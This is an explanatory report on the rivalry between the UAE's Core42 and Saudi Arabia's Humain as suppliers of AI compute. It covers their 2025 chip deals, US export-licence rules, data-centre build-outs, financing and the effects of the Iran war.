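# Core42 and Humain: the UAE and Saudi Arabia compete to supply AI computing

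## The two companies and the deals of May 2025

Core42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Riyadh are state-backed companies that buy advanced American computer chips in bulk and sell access to them. Core42 belongs to G42, the technology group that leads the artificial intelligence (AI) plans of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Humain belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, which launched it in May 2025. Both governments hope to rely less on oil and more on selling computing power, at home and abroad, and each wants its country to be the Gulf's main AI hub. Many of the large agreements behind that rivalry date from one week in May 2025, when President Donald Trump toured the region.

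Core42 and Humain sell compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. It comes from AI chips, or graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel. Nvidia dominates the market for these chips, and AMD competes with it. Companies state compute either in chips or in the electricity a data centre can draw, measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), so their announcements are hard to compare. Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, a US think tank, estimated that five gigawatts would support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, The National (2025) reported. That is roughly two kilowatts per chip.

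### Core42 and its parent

G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. The ruling family, the Abu Dhabi sovereign fund Mubadala and the American private equity firm Silver Lake hold stakes in the group, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025). Microsoft agreed in April 2024 to invest $1.5 billion in G42. The company has a seat on G42's board and is its biggest customer, according to *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025).

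G42's subsidiary Khazna builds and runs data centres, including their power and cooling. Another subsidiary, Core42, operates the chips inside them and sells cloud services. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS based on a research visit in late 2024, reported that G42 held 60% of Khazna and the state telecoms company e& held the other 40%. The BBC, in *The Gulf bets big on AI as it seeks the 'new oil'*, later counted 29 Khazna data centres across the UAE.

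Core42 rents chips by the hour, at published prices starting from $2.50 for an Nvidia H100 and $5 for the newer B200. Customers who do not want to manage chips can pay to use ready-made models through a service called Compass. For governments, Core42 offers a version of Microsoft's Azure cloud with its own control software, which keeps critical data inside national borders. The industry calls this sovereign compute, meaning capacity that is located in a country and subject to its law. Core42 also offers chips from AMD, Qualcomm and the start-up Cerebras, and its staff told the CSIS researchers that they did not want customers to have to care which chip they were using. Its website advertises access to more than 86,000 GPUs, but further down it gives a total of 76,000 "deployed/planned".

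Microsoft has invested in G42, rents space in its data centres and supplies its cloud software. CSIS learned that G42 and Khazna were building three data centres for Microsoft in the UAE, two of 30 MW and one of 100 MW, with room for about 80,000 to 90,000 H100 chips in total. G42 wanted ten to a hundred times more than that well before Trump's visit, but lacked American permission.

Washington hesitated because of G42's history with China. To clear the way for Microsoft's investment, G42 agreed to cut ties with Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker. G42's representatives told CSIS that they had scrapped $1.7–2 billion worth of Chinese hardware, though one of them admitted that much of it had already lost its value. The company also gave up its investments in Chinese technology firms. CSIS is somewhat suspicious of that step because the holdings reportedly went to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment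 company that Sheikh Tahnoon also oversees.

Core42 also runs chips in the United States, where it needs no export licence because the hardware never leaves the country. At the time of the tour, Patel and colleagues listed a 10 MW data centre in Fort Worth, Texas, and a 70 MW campus in upstate New York. The New York site, Lake Mariner, belongs to TeraWulf, a bitcoin-mining company that has moved into AI hosting. TeraWulf values the Core42 leases, which cover 72.5 MW, at about $1.1 billion over ten years. Such projects can take longer than planned. When G42 announced the leases, it expected TeraWulf to hand over the space in phases between the first and third quarters of 2025. On 30 September 2025, the last day of that window, Lake Mariner had 22.5 MW of AI hosting capacity running.

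The site has grown since. In November 2025 Core42 commissioned a supercomputer there with more than 9,000 AMD chips, which ranked 20th in the world, according to Middle East AI News' *Core42 US footprint expands, adding 20MW in Minneapolis*. In 2026 the company expanded the cluster from 18 MW to 60 MW, according to the same outlet's *Core42 expands US AI compute with 42MW Buffalo expansion*. It also leased 20 MW in a converted office building in Minneapolis, and it has machines in Sunnyvale and Stockton, California.

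### Humain

Humain had no comparable record in May 2025, because it was days old. It is owned by the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, and its chief executive is Tareq Amin. The company says its business covers data centres, cloud infrastructure, AI models, and applications for companies and governments. Its best-known models are the ALLaM family, which are large language models (systems that read and write text) built for Arabic. Humain's side developed them with SDAIA, the Saudi data and AI authority.

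Humain therefore does in one company the work that the Emiratis divide among several, with Khazna providing the buildings, Core42 the cloud, and other parts of G42 building the models. It was unclear whether a newcomer could do all of this. Patel and colleagues wrote that local Saudi efforts were less mature than G42 and that Humain's exact role, "part cloud provider, part LLM-and-agent shop", was not yet clear. They added that American hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, already dominated the Saudi market. In a May 2026 release carried by AAP, Humain still described itself under the same four headings.

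### Export licences and the AI Diffusion Rule

Neither company can buy the best AI chips without an export licence, which is the US government's permission to send a controlled item to a foreign buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides who gets one. Washington cut China off from advanced AI chips in 2022. *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025) reports that a year later Washington extended the licence requirement to other countries, including the UAE, because it feared that China would get the chips through middlemen. That fear covers both diversion, the physical transfer of chips from an approved buyer to a forbidden one, and remote access, in which a customer in China rents chips over the network while they stay in the Gulf.

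BIS also sorts countries into groups by how freely American companies may send them controlled goods. In early 2025 both Gulf states were in group D:4, together with Pakistan and Yemen. One Emirati official objected to the CSIS researchers about "being grouped with our crazy neighbors". (The UAE left that company in July 2026, when Washington moved it to the favoured group A:5.)

In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule to control the spread of advanced American chips to data centres abroad. The rule required licences worldwide for exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025). This was new for most countries, but Gulf buyers already needed licences, so the limit on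 quantity mattered more to them. Hawkins and colleagues reported that a deal then under discussion would give G42 the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100 chips, around four times what the rule would have allowed it. This implies a ceiling for G42 of roughly 250,000 to 375,000 H100s.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, but on 13 May, with Trump already in Riyadh, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. In the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) release *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the department objected that the rule would have downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". BIS told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule and said that it would formally rescind it by regulation and issue a replacement later.

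The rescission removed the upcoming limits on quantity but left the 2023 licence requirement in place, so every chip that Humain or G42 agreed to buy that week still needed a licence.

### The Saudi deals

Humain and its suppliers announced their two largest deals on 13 May. Under what NVIDIA (2025) called a "strategic partnership", Humain would build data centres of up to 500 MW over five years, with several hundred thousand of Nvidia's most advanced GPUs. The first phase would be a supercomputer with 18,000 GB300 chips, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Nvidia gave no price or delivery date, though Patel and colleagues treat the 18,000 chips as a firm order and say the build-out starts in 2026. At Heim's figure of two kilowatts a chip, 500 MW would power about 250,000 chips, so the first phase would be about 7% of the plan.

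The AMD deal looks more like a contract, at least in its wording. AMD (2025) announced an "agreement" under which the two parties would invest up to $10 billion to deploy 500 MW over five years. Humain would handle the data centres, power and fibre links, and AMD would supply chips and software. The planned network runs "from the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia to the United States", so some of that capacity may be outside Saudi Arabia. The cautionary note for investors at the end, however, gives the figure as "up to 500 megawatts" and lists export regulations and licensing requirements among the risks to the plan.

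Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, made a less firm commitment. Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN Announce Groundbreaking AI Zone to Accelerate AI Adoption* describes the two companies' "plans to invest" more than $5 billion in an AI Zone, a cluster of AWS servers and AI services in the kingdom. The sum includes training for Saudi workers, but the companies did not say how much each would pay. This is in addition to the $5.3 billion that Amazon was already spending on an ordinary cloud region in Saudi Arabia. Six months later, Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN Expand Partnership with NVIDIA AI Infrastructure* (2025) still described the zone as "planned".

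Humain signed only a memorandum of understanding with Qualcomm, which makes phone chips. Qualcomm (2025) described an "intent to enter a strategic collaboration" in which it would develop data centre processors for Humain's cloud, and Humain's ALLaM models would run on devices with Qualcomm chips. The announcement contains no sums or quantities, and Patel and colleagues call the memorandum non-binding.

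The White House's summary of Trump's visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025), does not mention Humain. It lists $20 billion from DataVolt, a Saudi data centre developer, for AI data centres and energy infrastructure in the United States, and $80 billion that Google, Oracle, AMD and other companies, including DataVolt, were committing in the United States and Saudi Arabia.

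### The Emirati deals and the reported quota

Two days later, in Abu Dhabi, the US and UAE governments made the main announcement. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a five-gigawatt AI campus covering ten square miles, the largest outside the United States, powered by nuclear, solar and gas. Work was starting on a first phase of one gigawatt. G42 would build the campus and American companies would help operate it. Its compute was for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers", and the two governments would tighten checks on who the customers were. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, however, said that American companies would operate the data centres, not just help. Either way, G42 would mainly provide the facilities for others to use. The first phase soon became known as Stargate UAE, with OpenAI and Oracle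 as operators and an opening stage of 200 MW due in 2026.

The campus depends on an AI agreement that the two governments signed during the visit. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE committed to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres at least as large and as powerful as its own. It also promised to bring its national security rules closer to those of the United States and to protect American technology from diversion. Core42's sites in Texas and New York predate the agreement, but the company's later American expansion fits the terms.

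Neither government published a number of chips. The best-known figure comes from Hawkins and colleagues, writing for Bloomberg on 13 May, and from Reuters on 15 May. Both cited anonymous sources who described a draft agreement under which the UAE could import 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year from 2025 to at least 2027. One-fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies with data centres in the country. Reuters added that the arrangement might run until 2030, that its terms could still change, and that opposition inside the US government had grown over the previous day. One of its sources said a working group would decide later what counted as an advanced chip. On 16 May, Patel and colleagues described a "guaranteed import quota", a stronger claim than either news report supports.

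At 100,000 chips a year, G42 would receive 300,000 over three years. Bloomberg's sources put its share at the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s, so they must have been counting chips worth between three and five H100s each. BIS later approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia exports to the UAE under the May agreement, TechInformed reported, after the UAE had committed to making matching investments in the United States.

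| Deal | Size | Form in May 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humain–Nvidia | 18,000 GB300 chips first; up to 500 MW over five years | Partnership announced by the companies, no price | NVIDIA |
| Humain–AMD | 500 MW over five years, up to $10 billion | Agreement announced by the companies | AMD |
| Humain–Amazon | More than $5 billion | Announced plan | Amazon |
| Humain–Qualcomm | No figures | Non-binding memorandum | Qualcomm |
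| Abu Dhabi campus | 5 GW, with a first phase of 1 GW | Government announcement alongside a signed agreement between states | U.S. Department of Commerce |
| UAE chip quota | 500,000 a year, 20% of them for G42 | Press reports of a draft | Hawkins and colleagues; Malay Mail |

### 100,000 chips against 18,000

G42's 20 per cent share of the 500,000 chips would be 100,000, more than five times Humain's first 18,000, but the two numbers measure different things. The 100,000 is an annual ceiling, and G42 could import far fewer, depending on what it could pay for and house. Humain's 18,000 is a first instalment and does not indicate the most it may buy. Humain and Nvidia gave the 18,000 figure on the record, while the 100,000 rests on unnamed people describing a draft.

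It is fairer to compare the two companies over the same five years. If the quota lasted until 2030, G42 could import 500,000 chips. Humain's plans with Nvidia and AMD add up to one gigawatt, which at Heim's rate is also about 500,000 chips, though the figure would shift somewhat because AMD's chips use different amounts of power. On paper, then, the two companies were roughly equal after the tour. Humain still lacked permission for its planned purchases, while G42 had preliminary permission but no purchase arranged.

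The gap between the two countries was much wider because of American companies. Their 80% of the quota would bring another 400,000 chips a year to the UAE, raising the country's total to 2.5 million over five years, the same number that Heim thought the Abu Dhabi campus could power. No one reported a similar quota for Saudi Arabia. Hawkins and colleagues wrote only that the US government was considering a separate agreement to give the kingdom more access to advanced chips.

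## What each side has built, sold and financed since

Most of the capacity the two sides announced in May 2025 did not yet exist eighteen months later. Abu Dhabi is due to open the larger project, a 200 MW block, before the end of 2026. Humain has more projects, but each is smaller and most will not start until 2027 or 2028. Core42 already rents out working chips, including its cluster in New York State, while Humain's announcements in the autumn of 2026 mostly concern chips still to come.

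### Abu Dhabi's first 200 MW

Construction of Stargate UAE, the one-gigawatt first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus, began in 2025. The project will cost $30 billion, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Besides its operators, OpenAI and Oracle, it involves Cisco, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

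Core42 is not on that list. Its sister company Khazna handles the buildings and power, and the American partners will run the computers, which leaves no obvious role for G42's own cloud company. Core42 could still become a tenant, since the May 2025 terms do not reserve the campus for hyperscalers. For now, G42's largest project does not add to the capacity Core42 can sell.

The planned opening date has not changed so far. In June 2026 TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) gave it as the end of the year. In September Khazna said it still planned to switch on the first 200 MW in the fourth quarter, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), an Arabic version of a Bloomberg report on Gulf data centres. In late October G42 was still promising to open the site in 2026 but gave no exact date. On 17 November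 a newswire article, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), described the 200 MW as "supposed to be live this year". With six weeks of the year left, there was no public sign that the site was running.

The rest of the campus is much less certain. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that at its full five gigawatts, the campus could use a quarter as much power as the whole UAE does now. The war with Iran has also led the Emirati authorities to reconsider where to put most of the campus.

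### Humain's projects

Humain aims to have 1.9 GW of AI computing capacity in Saudi Arabia by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034, according to *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026). Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) gives a 2030 target of 3 GW, though the two figures may count different things. Official Saudi data cited by Hancock put the whole kingdom's data centre capacity at 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021. To reach even the lower 2030 target, Humain alone would have to build about four times that 2026 total in under five years.

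Humain's nearest project is an expansion of its Nvidia partnership, announced in October 2026. It plans to add up to 84 MW, or about 27,000 chips, in two stages. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) describes the first as about 6,000 B300 chips (14 MW), with deployment starting in the fourth quarter of 2026. The second is about 21,000 chips (70 MW) from Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin. Of this, 50 MW is for an unnamed American customer, targeted for June 2027, and 20 MW is for Humain's own cloud a month or two later. Both parts of the Rubin stage still depended on final agreements. Humain did not say whether the 84 MW counts towards its earlier targets, which include 500 MW, set in May 2025, and up to 600,000 Nvidia chips in Saudi Arabia and the United States over three years, set in November 2025.

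Humain's largest building site is at Oxagon, the industrial district of Neom, a planned city region on the Red Sea coast. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that the two companies started work there in September 2026 on 100 MW, part of a 360 MW phase. MEED expects the 100 MW in 2028, whereas Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) reports that the site will open in phases from the fourth quarter of 2027. Both schedules are slower than the one in DataVolt's original deal with Neom, signed in February 2025, which called for 1.5 GW in operation by 2028. The partners still plan to reach 1.5 GW, but now expect about a fifteenth of it by 2028.

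In Riyadh, Humain has so far only asked builders to bid on a 100 MW AI data centre. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) puts the contract for engineering, equipment and construction at an estimated $1 billion, with an option to double the site's capacity to 200 MW.

American partners account for the rest. Amazon said in late summer 2026 that it would provide up to 50 MW in the first Saudi AI Zone by 2028, Al-Eqtisadiah reported. The May 2025 plan had no size or date. Humain also announced an expansion with AMD and the network equipment maker Cisco (Combs, 2026, *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*). Hancock reports that Humain has secured a deal with Elon Musk's xAI, but doesn't give its size.

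| Project | Size | State in autumn 2026 | Expected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, opening stage | 200 MW | Under construction | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Al-Eqtisadiah |
| Rest of the Abu Dhabi campus | 4.8 GW | First gigawatt under construction, remainder under review | No date | The Straits Times |
| Humain–Nvidia, B300 chips | 14 MW | Planned | From fourth quarter of 2026 | EconoTimes |
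| Humain–Nvidia, Rubin chips | 70 MW | Awaiting final agreements | June to August 2027 | EconoTimes |
| Oxagon, first stage | 100 MW | Under construction | Late 2027 or 2028 | Arab News; MEED |
| Amazon's Saudi AI Zone | Up to 50 MW | Announced | By 2028 | Al-Eqtisadiah |
| Humain, Riyadh | 100 MW, option for 200 | Out to tender | No date | MEED |

The Saudi rows add up to about 330 MW if none of them overlap. That is less than a fifth of the 1.9 GW target, although the xAI, AMD and Cisco plans would add to the total.

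### From megawatts to chips

In October, Humain gave figures of 84 MW and 27,000 chips for its expansion, or about 3.1 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, Abu Dhabi's 200 MW would power roughly 64,000 chips, more than twice as many as Humain's whole expansion.

The estimate depends on the chip generation. Humain's B300 stage works out to 2.3 kilowatts per chip and its Rubin stage to 3.3, so 200 MW could hold about 86,000 of the older chips or 60,000 of the newer ones. Each newer chip does more work, so a site with fewer of them does not necessarily have less computing capacity.

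The number of chips also depends on what the megawatts include. A Japanese consortium plans to put 27,500 Rubin chips in a 140 MW data centre (James, 2026, *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure*). That is 5.1 kilowatts a chip, about 50% more than Humain's figure for the same generation. The consortium's figure may include cooling and other building loads, and Humain's only the computers. If Abu Dhabi's 200 MW also includes those loads, it would power only about 39,000 Rubin chips.

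All of these rates are higher than the two kilowatts per chip that Heim's 2025 estimate implied. At 3.1 kilowatts per chip, the gigawatt that Humain planned with Nvidia and AMD would hold about 320,000 chips, not 500,000.

### Who will use the capacity

Abu Dhabi's main advantage is that OpenAI has agreed to operate the first phase. According to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026), OpenAI also signed agreements there in November 2026 on energy, investment and public services, and Gulf funds were reportedly discussing taking part in a financing round of $20–30 billion. Abu Dhabi may therefore end up financing its own anchor tenant. OpenAI's plans abroad warrant some caution, however, because Al-Eqtisadiah reported that the company had scaled back other foreign Stargate sites and dropped the name from newer projects.

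The UAE government will be a large customer too. In April 2026 it set a goal of using AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, in half of its sectors, services and operations within two years. Sales abroad are more speculative. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, wants the country to export AI services and has said the campus could reach about four billion people. EconoTimes points out that this estimate of potential reach has no published method behind it, and that G42's announcement of the campus names no overseas customers.

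Core42's own sales effort is mostly in sovereign cloud, where it relies on established partners. In July 2026 it joined the telecoms company e& to sell Sovereign AI Compute to organisations in the UAE and abroad. Core42 supplies the cloud, and e& supplies the national network, secure connections and professional services, according to Telecompaper's *E& UAE and Core42 offer Sovereign AI Compute*. In October Core42 opened a programme that lets software firms and resellers run their products on its public cloud using Microsoft's Azure services, according to Telecompaper's *Core42 launches partner programme*.

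Core42 is also pursuing government and foreign industrial customers through two memoranda of understanding, neither of which is yet an order for computing time. It will develop a cloud with the UAE Cyber Security Council for government work classified Secret and Top Secret, according to The Datatech Times' *Core42 and UAE Cyber Security Council sign sovereign AI cloud MoU* (2026). The Datatech Times' *Core42 and Assolombarda sign MoU on sovereign AI for Lombardy firms* (2026) reports that Core42 will share its expertise with 7,158 industrial companies through the data platform of Assolombarda, an association of companies in northern Italy. The Cyber Security Council agreement seems more likely to lead to an order, because a government cannot easily send top-secret data to a foreign provider.

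Humain has fewer named customers and needs outside customers more. The unnamed American company would take 50 of the 84 MW in the Nvidia expansion, or about 60%. At Oxagon the first customer is Nebius, a cloud company based in the Netherlands, which has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW, half of the capacity now under construction there. Nebius rents computing power to others, so the strength of its commitment depends on its own sales. Humain will also host the models of Reflection AI, a developer that publishes its models for others to run. The two companies are still exploring whether Reflection will also buy computing capacity, according to The Datatech Times' *HUMAIN and Reflection AI partner on Saudi sovereign deployment* (2026).

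Humain also plans to attract users by investing in them. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, has said that a planned $10 billion venture capital fund could start by the end of 2026 and might be larger. Hancock reports that Humain will only back companies that agree to do some of their computing in Saudi data centres or to employ people in the kingdom. This could fill servers quickly, but it would also make Humain's sales harder to interpret, since some of the revenue would come from companies it had funded.

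### Paying for it

Humain's money has so far come mostly from the Saudi state. Its two latest loans, signed on 8 November 2026 and worth up to $667 million together, are from Infra, the kingdom's National Infrastructure Fund. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), up to $293.3 million is for chips, enough for about 25 MW, and up to $373.3 million is for substations, transmission lines and grid connections that could later serve 1 GW of computers. The loans turn just over half of a non-binding framework from January 2026 into firm agreements.

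The simpler explanation for the larger grid loan is that a substation lasts for decades and makes sense to build at full size once, whereas chips lose value quickly and Humain can buy them as customers sign up. Humain also needs American permission for the chips but not for power lines. Nexithon Technologies instead reads the loan as a bet that electricity connections will become scarcer than chips, which may be right.

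The loans give a rough idea of what Humain's targets would cost. The chip loan comes to about $12 million per megawatt, and the Riyadh tender to $10 million per megawatt for the building. Together they imply a cost of more than $40 billion for 1.9 GW. At Stargate UAE's price of $30 billion per gigawatt, the same capacity would cost $57 billion. Both estimates are crude, because the loan may not cover the full price of the chips, and partners such as Amazon and DataVolt will presumably pay for part of the capacity.

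Humain has identified about $5.8 billion of that, a seventh of the lower estimate, from the Infra loans and two other sources. Saudi Aramco, the state-controlled oil company, has acquired 49% of Humain, leaving PIF with 51%, and Arab News puts the associated contributions for future investment at SR9.9 billion, about $2.6 billion. Humain also hopes to raise a $2.5 billion fund for new data centres from Saudi and foreign investors, who have not yet committed the money.

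The company therefore wants to sell shares to the public. Amin is assembling a team to prepare a listing and said in October 2025 that he aimed to list in both Riyadh and New York by 2029. Kurt Davis Jr of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that PIF has been telling its companies to rely less on state money, and that a listing would also lower Humain's borrowing costs. But he saw a problem with the timing, because in 2029 Humain would be asking the public to invest "mid-construction, with most of its capex still ahead of it".

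G42 is also looking for outside money, and its executives have held early talks with American companies about selling them a majority stake. MGX, an investment company also based in Abu Dhabi, raised $49 billion in July 2026 for one of the largest AI funds ever, according to Al-Eqtisadiah. That is more than eight times the total Humain has identified so far, though the money is not reserved for G42's data centres.

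### What the Iran war did

The war that began in February 2026 made data centres in the Gulf military targets. Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, and in March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In July satellite pictures showed damage to two Amazon sites in Bahrain after Iran said it had aimed missiles at them. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, The Straits Times reported.

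Stargate UAE has not been damaged, according to these accounts, but Iran has threatened it directly. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video with a map purportedly showing the site. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has been attacked by Iran during the war. Building a single ten-square-mile site near such a base was reasonable when the main concerns were land and power, but it is a poor choice in a missile war.

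Six people told Reuters that the Emirati authorities are revising the plan. The first phase would go ahead at the original site with added protection, and the rest would become a network of data centres across the country. Officials are considering putting some facilities underground, and the most sensitive ones, such as those with military data, inside mountains. The redesign also includes missile and drone interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling. Reuters could not establish how this would affect the cost or the timetable. G42 said that work was "progressing as planned" but that the details were under continuous review.

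Dispersal has drawbacks beyond the expense of concrete and interceptors. A five-gigawatt campus was appealing because very large numbers of chips could share power plants, cooling and fast links at one site. Several smaller sites would need more of each, and they would suit ordinary cloud services better than training a very large model, which works best when the chips are close together.

Saudi Arabia's data centres seem to have suffered less damage. The strikes described above hit the UAE and Bahrain, and Humain says its timetable has not changed. Oxagon's location, on the far side of the peninsula from Iran, may become a selling point, although the distance does not put it out of missile range. Amazon made its 50 MW commitment in Saudi Arabia after its losses elsewhere in the Gulf. Microsoft confirmed that its new Saudi data centre region would open to customers in November 2026.

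The commercial damage is harder to measure. Khazna said that demand and customers' confidence had not fallen, though it has a commercial interest in saying so. Winston Ma, an investor and New York University professor, told Bloomberg that Western cloud companies would probably spread their data centres more widely as a hedge. He argued that Gulf funds can pay for buildings and electricity, but that without long-term commitments from those companies the projects could end up as expensive buildings without servers. An adviser to data centre operators at FTI Capital Advisors found that local investors were undeterred, while some foreign investors were continuing much as before and others preferred to wait. Humain has more to lose from that hesitation, because its $2.5 billion fund and its listing both depend on foreign investors and most of its data centres are still unbuilt.

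## US export rules and why they treat Core42 and Humain differently

Since July 2026, Core42 has been able to import advanced Nvidia chips into the UAE without first applying to the US government, while Humain still needs a licence to bring the same chips into Saudi Arabia. In November 2025 the US government gave both companies permission to buy the same number of chips, but it later rewrote the rules for the UAE.

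### Equal licences in November 2025

The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* set the same ceiling for G42 and Humain, the equivalent of 35,000 GB300 chips each. The department released it on 19 November 2025 (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). Both approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not publish. Its Bureau of Industry and Security was still discussing these requirements with the companies at the time, so they may differ between the two.

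For Humain, 35,000 chips was almost twice the 18,000 planned for its first phase with Nvidia, but for G42 it was about a third of the 100,000 a year that the draft quota reportedly gave it. At 2.3 kilowatts per chip, the rate in Humain's later B300 plans, 35,000 chips would need about 80 MW, less than a sixth of the 500 MW that Humain wanted to build with Nvidia.

The department set the allowance in GB300 equivalents, so more powerful chips use it up faster. If Humain's original 18,000 chips and the 6,000 B300s it announced in October 2026 are separate purchases, they come to about 24,000. The 21,000 Rubin chips it wants for 2027 would take the total to at least 45,000, so Humain will probably need another licence for some of them, unless it already has one that neither side has announced.

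In the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), Mohammed Soliman described the approvals as a core part of the Trump administration's "Compute Diplomacy" and as a regulatory precedent. But within eight months, the UAE had a much better arrangement than the one he described.

### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

BIS published the new arrangement in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. It took effect on 10 July 2026. BIS cited the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, its investments in the United States and its role in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran.

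The rule first moves the UAE from country groups D:3 and D:4, which restrict goods useful for chemical and biological weapons and for missiles, to group A:5. Exporters can now use more licence exceptions, which are standing permissions to ship certain goods without an individual licence. Before the change, for example, a company could not use the exception for temporary exports to display a drone subject to missile-technology controls at an Emirati defence show.

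The move to A:5 would by itself have removed the licence requirement for AI chips for most buyers in the UAE. American regulations required a licence worldwide, but since May 2025 BIS had enforced this only for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in A:5 or A:6. BIS therefore announced that it would keep enforcing the requirement in the UAE despite the move. It also rewrote a separate provision on less powerful AI chips to name the UAE.

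In *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), the law firm Squire Patton Boggs objected to press coverage that described controlled goods and computing hardware as licence-free for the whole UAE. Combs (2026) reports in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, also complained of "inaccurate" commentary and argued that the change in the UAE's status would strengthen AI security.

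Under the exemption, exporters need no licence for AI chips if the final recipient and all the end users are on a list of approved entities. BIS put UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, on the list, but excluded state-owned corporations and the agencies' contractors and grantees. The state telecoms company e&, for example, cannot use the government's approval to import chips for the service it sells with Core42, so Core42 has to be the recipient.

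The companies on the list are G42, Core42 and eight American firms: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The American firms have better terms, because their approval has no expiry date and covers all their subsidiaries, whereas G42's entry names only G42 Cloud Technology, and Core42 has a separate entry. Khazna, which runs G42's buildings, is not named and would probably need a licence to import chips for its own use.

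The American firms can also use the Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) exception for other sensitive goods, including thermal cameras for guarding data centres. The law firm Steptoe notes that G42 and Core42 cannot use it. STA could also spare an Emirati investor some compulsory filings with the committee that reviews foreign investments in the United States, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). G42 and Core42 do not get that benefit either.

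BIS did not put the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX on the list, but it intends to look favourably on licence applications that involve MGX. Morgan Lewis notes that this intention appears only in the introduction to the rule, not in the regulation itself, so exporters still need to apply for a licence.

Other companies can ask BIS to add them. The Commerce Secretary consults the Secretary of State and the national security adviser, and has 30 days to decide. BIS then has five days to tell the applicant. BIS says it will consider each company's ability to comply with the rules and its record of doing so.

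The list sets no limit on the number of chips and has no published security conditions specific to G42 or Core42. It is looser than the November 2025 licences on both points, and critics have asked what the United States got in return (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026, *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*). Limits may still apply in practice, because BIS describes the new access as consistent with the May 2025 agreement between the two governments, and the detailed terms of that agreement are not public.

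### G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies"

The approval for G42 and Core42 expires automatically on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. In its introduction to the rule, BIS says that if the two have not "become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply to stay on the list. An American takeover may not be enough by itself, because as the regulation is written, BIS would still have to give notice to stop the approval from expiring.

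BIS did not define "US company", as Morgan Lewis also notes. The term could mean a company registered in the United States, headquartered there or controlled by Americans. Elsewhere the rule refers to "U.S.-headquartered" companies, and for Chinese businesses BIS looks at where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. If BIS applied the same test here, an American holding company would not make Core42 a US company as long as G42 in Abu Dhabi owned that holding company.

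G42 has considered selling shares to American investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). The report came out on 15 July, five days after the rule took effect. As of early December 2026, G42's talks about selling a majority stake to American companies had not led to an announced deal. The group could instead set up an American entity for its computing business, but without a definition from BIS it cannot be sure that this would satisfy the condition.

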